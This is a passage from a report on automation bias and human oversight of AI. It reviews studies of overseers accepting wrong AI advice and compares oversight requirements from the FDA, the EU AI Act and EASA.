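Training on past mistakes can also go out of date when the software changes. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes general-purpose AI as uneven, because it can do some very hard tasks but fails at others that seem simpler. With a system like that, a person can't guess where the next mistake will be from how difficult a case is.

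### Whether experts do better on their own work

Many of these experiments used people with no stake in the task and little knowledge of it, so the results may exaggerate how readily professionals accept bad advice. Ziadeh and Knoche looked for this pattern in published studies and counted nine that found automation bias and four that did not. In five of the nine, the participants were crowdworkers on unfamiliar tasks, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two others used people with relevant training but gave them work unlike their own, such as medical students labelling articles by topic. Experts doing realistic tasks showed much weaker bias in three studies and none in the remaining four.

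The pattern is plausible because experts doing their own work have a reason to check and know what a mistake looks like, as the emissions experiment suggests. But Ziadeh and Knoche noticed it after the fact, among studies that differed in many other ways. Their categories also add up to ten studies with bias instead of nine. A proper test would give experts and novices the same task with the same AI errors.

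The medical experiments described earlier also count against the strong claim that expertise and realistic work guarantee appropriate reliance. The radiologists in Dratsch's study and the dermatologists in Küper's were doing familiar work, but the radiologists often accepted wrong advice and the dermatologists ignored most of the advice that would have corrected them. Expertise and realistic work probably help most when the expert can check the machine's answer against something other than the image or record that led to the machine's error.

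### Information, time, authority and the job itself

Most of the remedies above change what appears on a screen, whereas recent frameworks for human oversight start with the overseer's whole situation. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into monitoring and intervening. To monitor, a person must be able to get the relevant information in time, notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, she needs the permission, skill and willingness to act, and an action that will work in the circumstances. The Ethiopian Airlines crew, for example, had permission to disconnect the electric trim but then had no workable way to trim the aircraft.

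Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which a person is responsible for preventing harm but lacks the means to do it. Staffing and targets can have the same effect. A hospital that rewards radiologists for the number of scans they clear encourages them to accept the AI's output quickly, whatever its policy on checking.

The framework also spreads oversight across several people. A radiologist corrects today's report, a technical team checks many reports for a decline in the AI's performance, and a compliance officer can require the hospital to have the system retrained. This matters because one person rarely sees enough cases to detect a gradual change. When Gaube and colleagues tried their template on an AI system for hiring, they found that two people shared the formal duty of oversight and that each might leave it to the other. They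 also applied the template to automated insulin delivery, air traffic control and medical diagnosis. These exercises showed that the template can expose gaps in oversight arrangements, but they did not measure whether using it prevents harm.

An overseer also has to stay motivated. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), four groups of three psychologists or computer scientists checked an AI's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to work out where the AI was weak, or to concentrate on borderline cases where one point would matter.

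Afterwards, participants asked for clear responsibilities, insight into how the AI had reached its grades, a meaningful contribution to the result and contact with other overseers. Faas and colleagues connected these requests to research on work design, according to which good jobs offer variety, a chance to build skill, some autonomy, contact with other people and a tolerable workload. Confirming an AI's output all day offers little variety, skill-building or autonomy. Letting overseers grade some tests themselves could improve the job, and would also keep up their skill and provide independent marks to compare with the AI's.

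The workshops involved only 12 people and did not test whether the proposed designs help anyone catch more errors. The time limit is still informative, because Beck's participants spent an average of 48 seconds on each of their later tables and got about a third of them wrong. Before giving its overseers 15 seconds per decision, an organisation should insert some deliberate errors and measure how many they catch in that time.

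## What regulators require of human oversight

American and European rules on human oversight cover what an overseer must be able to see, understand and switch off. Both the US guidance and the EU's AI Act mention automation bias by name. But a manufacturer can usually comply by showing that someone has the information and authority to correct the machine, without measuring how often that person succeeds. Regulators rarely require a test of this, such as planting errors in an AI's output and counting how many its overseers catch.

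### When American law leaves the checking to the doctor

In 2016 the US Congress excluded some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, and so from regulation by the FDA. To be excluded, software must meet four conditions, which the FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains with examples. The guidance sets out the agency's current thinking and is not legally binding.

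| Condition | Software that meets it | Software that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals or patterns from sensors and laboratory instruments | Uses a single blood glucose result | Analyses readings from a continuous glucose monitor |
| 2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines | Matches a diagnosis to treatment guidelines | Uses genetic variants with no established relevance |
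| 3. It supports a health professional's decision or gives her recommendations | Ranks treatments for an irregular heartbeat | Calculates an insulin dose for the patient to take |
| 4. It lets the professional review the basis of a recommendation, so that she need not rely mainly on it | Lists treatments for kidney failure with the guidelines behind them | Sounds an alarm for a suspected stroke |

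The first condition keeps most sensor-driven tools under regulation. Software that marks tumours on mammograms or polyps on colonoscopy video analyses images, and an automated insulin pump responds to a pattern, which the FDA defines as repeated measurements. Hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings count as a pattern if software uses them to warn staff that a patient is getting worse, but routine vital signs taken at separate appointments generally don't.

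A sepsis model that uses only ordinary entries in the patient's record might meet the first condition. The FDA still lists sepsis alarms as devices, because they give a specific diagnosis or instruction and support an urgent decision.

Congress in effect decided that the FDA does not need to check software whose reasoning a doctor can check herself. To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers describe the intended users, the inputs, how they built and tested the algorithm, and any data missing for the patient. One of the FDA's examples is software, trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The doctor has enough time and training to review the suggestions, but the software still doesn't meet the condition because she can't tell which facts from the record it used or which of them mattered most.

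The fourth condition concerns whether a doctor could review a recommendation. The FDA does not ask developers to show that doctors who review recommendations find the mistakes, and says only that some developers may need to run usability tests. In Jabbour's experiment, heat maps showed clinicians that the AI was relying on the wrong part of an X-ray, and most clinicians did not act on that information. A developer could therefore disclose everything the FDA recommends and still sell software whose errors doctors miss.

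Regulated devices can face a stricter test. For software that marks suspicious areas on X-rays and scans, older FDA guidance describes studies in which readers interpret the same cases with and without the software. These studies measure how well the reader and the software do together. But readers can do much worse on cancers the software misses, as Chen's team found, without the average result showing it.

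### What changed in January 2026

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on clinical decision support software on 6 January 2026, and law firms disagreed about how much had changed. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) quoted the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, as saying the new version would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation", but found no fundamental deregulation. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) called the updates incremental. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) described a more hands-off agency that would let more products reach the market without its review. *“Deregulation” on the Menu*, published on JD Supra, reported that the FDA had removed its discussion of automation bias and urgent decisions, which would leave more software unregulated.

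In its 2022 guidance, transcribed in Innolitics' *FDA Guidance Clinical Decision Support Software*, the FDA discussed automation bias and urgency mainly under the third of four conditions that software must meet to avoid regulation as a device. Software for time-critical decisions automatically failed that condition. The 2026 version, transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), moves the discussion to the fourth condition. There the FDA says that it considers both the level of automation and the urgency of the decision, and that automation bias increases when a user has too little time to consider other information. Software for urgent decisions is still a device because it must meet all four conditions to be exempt.

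The FDA's own editing caused part of the confusion. The 6 January version still said in at least one place that time-critical software fails the third condition, which the National Law Review thought might be an oversight. The FDA deleted that wording when it reissued the guidance on 29 January. In March, two FDA officials confirmed in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026) that urgency no longer counts under the third condition but still does under the fourth. The JD Supra article is therefore right about the third condition but wrong to conclude that the FDA had given up the two factors.

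In 2022, the FDA said that automation bias may be more likely when software gives a single answer instead of a list of options. Its 2026 discussion drops this point but keeps the one about time pressure. Software that gives one specific recommendation still fails the third condition, but the FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

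In 2022, a risk score for a specific disease failed the third condition. Under the new policy, the FDA does not enforce its device rules on a score that tells doctors a patient's risk of future heart disease and stroke, based on weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. A score that predicts risk over the next 24 hours remains under full oversight because a doctor would have to act on it quickly.

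There is a reasonable case for the change. If only one antibiotic suits a patient, adding two poor alternatives gives the doctor more to read and might lead her to pick one of them. But the National Law Review points out that the FDA does not explain how it will judge whether an option is the only appropriate one. The software decides this for each patient before the doctor sees anything, and if it is wrong, she will see no sign in a single recommendation that another treatment exists. The changes are incremental for urgent alerts, as some firms said, but they do loosen the rules for single recommendations, as others said.

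### The FDA's consultations on generative and autonomous devices

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which states that it is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change of policy. The agency set a 19 October deadline for comments. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), formal policy could be months or years away.

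The paper rates the risk of each software function on two axes. The first is how independently the function acts, and it has four levels: giving information, directing someone towards an action, acting under a clinician's supervision and acting alone. The second is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the FDA's examples:

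| What the software does | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advises | Suggests hydrocortisone for a poison ivy rash | Advises whether chest pain needs emergency care |
| Acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat | Starts orders for a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke |

The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the rating. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that software for patients might need stricter controls than software for clinicians because patients have less expertise for recognising errors. The FDA would also count sending every patient to the emergency department as harm, so a manufacturer could not make its software look safe by having it raise constant alarms.

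Manufacturers would first test the finished product on up to ten kinds of ability, including admitting uncertainty, deferring to a clinician and pausing for human approval before an irreversible action. The communication category includes automation bias, empathy and plain language. Manufacturers would then confirm the results in one or more of five ways, ranging from tests on past patients' data to a prospective clinical study. One of these, shadow deployment, runs the software on current patients' data without showing staff the output, so it can measure how often the software is wrong but not whether staff would notice.

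On the first axis, supervised action ranks as less risky than autonomous action, which is justified only if the supervisor catches enough mistakes. In Choudhury's experiment, nurses and physicians accepted half of the AI's wrong recommendations. A manufacturer could lower its product's risk rating by adding an approval button that clinicians press almost every time. Covington notes that the FDA has not said how much evidence each part of the grid would require, so it is unclear whether a manufacturer would have to prove that the supervision works.

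Two other questions in the paper are whether AI agents, which plan and carry out several steps or use other software, need additional oversight, and whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring after a product goes on sale. The supervisory agents would not get tired, but someone would still have to check whether they miss the same errors as the product they monitor.

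Another FDA paper in November 2026 and a workshop in December cover autonomous robotic devices. These are also consultations and create no rules. In slides, the FDA defines autonomous devices as those that perform some tasks or make some decisions with little or no human intervention. Its examples include insulin pumps that adjust their own doses, implants that correct abnormal heart rhythms and surgical robots with autonomous assistance. A patient can't approve each correction a heart implant makes, so the most important evidence is about the implant's sensors and built-in limits.

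### The case for less testing before sale

In the August paper, the FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices through FDA review, has argued since 2024 that it should. It points out that a study before sale tests one version of the software on one group of patients, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company. Monitoring can detect failures that nobody predicted, and it continues after the software or the patients change.

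Delays in approval can harm patients as well as companies. If AI helps radiologists find more of the dangerous cancers, as the Swedish screening trial suggests it may, women go without that benefit until regulators approve the product.

Oversight is also hard to measure before software is in use. If the software is wrong in 1% of cases, researchers would need about 10,000 cases to see how overseers handle 100 natural errors. They could plant errors to save time, but people may check more carefully when errors are common. A hospital that monitors real use avoids this problem and has far more cases.

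The main objection to relying on monitoring is that the first patients bear the risk while the manufacturer collects evidence. Monitoring can also miss failures by the doctor overseeing the software. When a doctor accepts a wrong recommendation, the record shows agreement, as it does when both are right. A hospital could see 98% agreement and conclude that the software is excellent, although its doctors may have stopped checking.

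One of the FDA's options, having independent clinicians review a sample of real cases, would help with this. If the reviewers judged each case before seeing the software's output, they could estimate how many errors the doctors had let through. With such a review in place, lighter testing before sale seems reasonable for a product whose mistakes are mild and easy to reverse. It is much harder to defend for software that could cause a patient who is bleeding into the brain to be given a clot-dissolving drug.

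### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI as such, whereas the FDA rules described above apply to AI only when it is a medical device or part of one. Article 14(1) requires providers of "high-risk" systems (the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name) to design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Under Article 14(2), the purpose of this oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse.

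The third paragraph requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build a measure into the system, such as a screen that shows how certain a result is, or specify one for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to carry out. For example, a hospital might have to arrange a second reader.

The fourth paragraph lists what the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Earlier cases show why each ability may be less useful than it sounds:

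| Clause | The overseer must be able to | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Most of Bertović's trainee inspectors did not make all the checks they were supposed to make |
| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Skitka's students knew that the aid could fail and still followed most of its wrong instructions |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Heat maps did not stop clinicians from following a biased AI |
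| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The Ethiopian Airlines pilots switched off the electric trim but then could not trim by hand |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | A stopped insulin pump becomes dangerous if its user sleeps through the alarm |

The fifth paragraph applies only to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. Separate confirmation is a stronger safeguard than having two people check together, which did not reduce errors in Skitka's experiment with crews. The Act does not require separate confirmation for a medical diagnosis.

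Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These requirements cover several of the conditions in Gaube's framework, including the authority to intervene, and would be hard to reconcile with giving an overseer 15 seconds per decision.

A regulator could read the word "effectively" in the first paragraph as requiring proof that overseers catch errors. Providers must also include an assessment of the necessary oversight measures in their technical documents. But the Act sets no minimum detection rate and does not require a test with known errors. Industrial alarm guides, by comparison, give a figure for how many alarms one operator can handle. Clause (b) is especially weak because it requires only that overseers can stay aware of automation bias, not that they can resist it.

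European standards bodies are writing technical standards that could add such tests, but the work is late. The European Commission gave the delay as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Companies would otherwise have had to comply before knowing what compliance involved. The law postponing the rules, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026.

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
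|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act, such as emergency patient triage or safety functions in electricity supply | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by EU product-safety law, including many medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Medical AI falls into the second row if it is a device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess before sale. Mammography software would normally qualify. In December 2025, as part of a separate revision of the medical device rules, the Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act under which Article 14 would not apply to them directly. The EU would instead have to take Article 14's requirements into account when writing further rules for devices. Manufacturers could then avoid having to satisfy two overlapping laws, but patients would not have the same protection until those further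 rules were in place.

### Human and AI teamwork in European aviation

The AI Act already treats aircraft in this indirect way, so the detailed requirements for AI in aviation fall to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). It classifies AI systems by how they share work and authority with a person:

| Level | What the AI does | The person's role |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | Gathers or presents information | Decides and acts |
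| 1B, assistance | Suggests decisions or actions | Chooses among them |
| 2A, cooperation | Carries out assigned tasks | Directs the AI and keeps full authority |
| 2B, collaboration | Works towards a shared goal and can adjust who does what | Shares some authority but can take over |
| 3A | Decides and acts | Can override it |
| 3B | Decides and acts | Cannot override it |

The step from 2A to 2B matters most for oversight. At 2A the pilot has assigned the tasks and knows which ones are hers. At 2B the division of work can change during the flight, so she also has to keep track of what the AI is doing and which tasks are left to her. If she misses a change, she could leave a task undone because she thinks the AI is doing it.

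In November 2025 EASA published its first proposed rules on AI trustworthiness, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, and took comments until February 2026. The proposal covers levels 1 and 2, and EASA planned a second proposal to apply the requirements to particular areas of aviation. Companies do not have to follow these proposals unless EASA adopts them.

EASA's approach is more likely than Article 14 to produce evidence about the overseer. EASA treats the interaction between person and AI as part of the design that a manufacturer must justify, and aviation regulators are used to seeing new cockpit equipment tested with pilots in simulators. But a simulator test is useful only if it reproduces the fault realistically, and Boeing's tests for the 737 MAX left out the alerts that a failed sensor would set off.

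The proposal also covers only systems built with machine learning. MCAS followed fixed rules written by its engineers, so EASA's AI requirements would not have applied to it, even though it moved the stabiliser without the pilots' approval. For such software, protection still depends on ordinary certification and on whether the assumptions about pilots used in certification are realistic.
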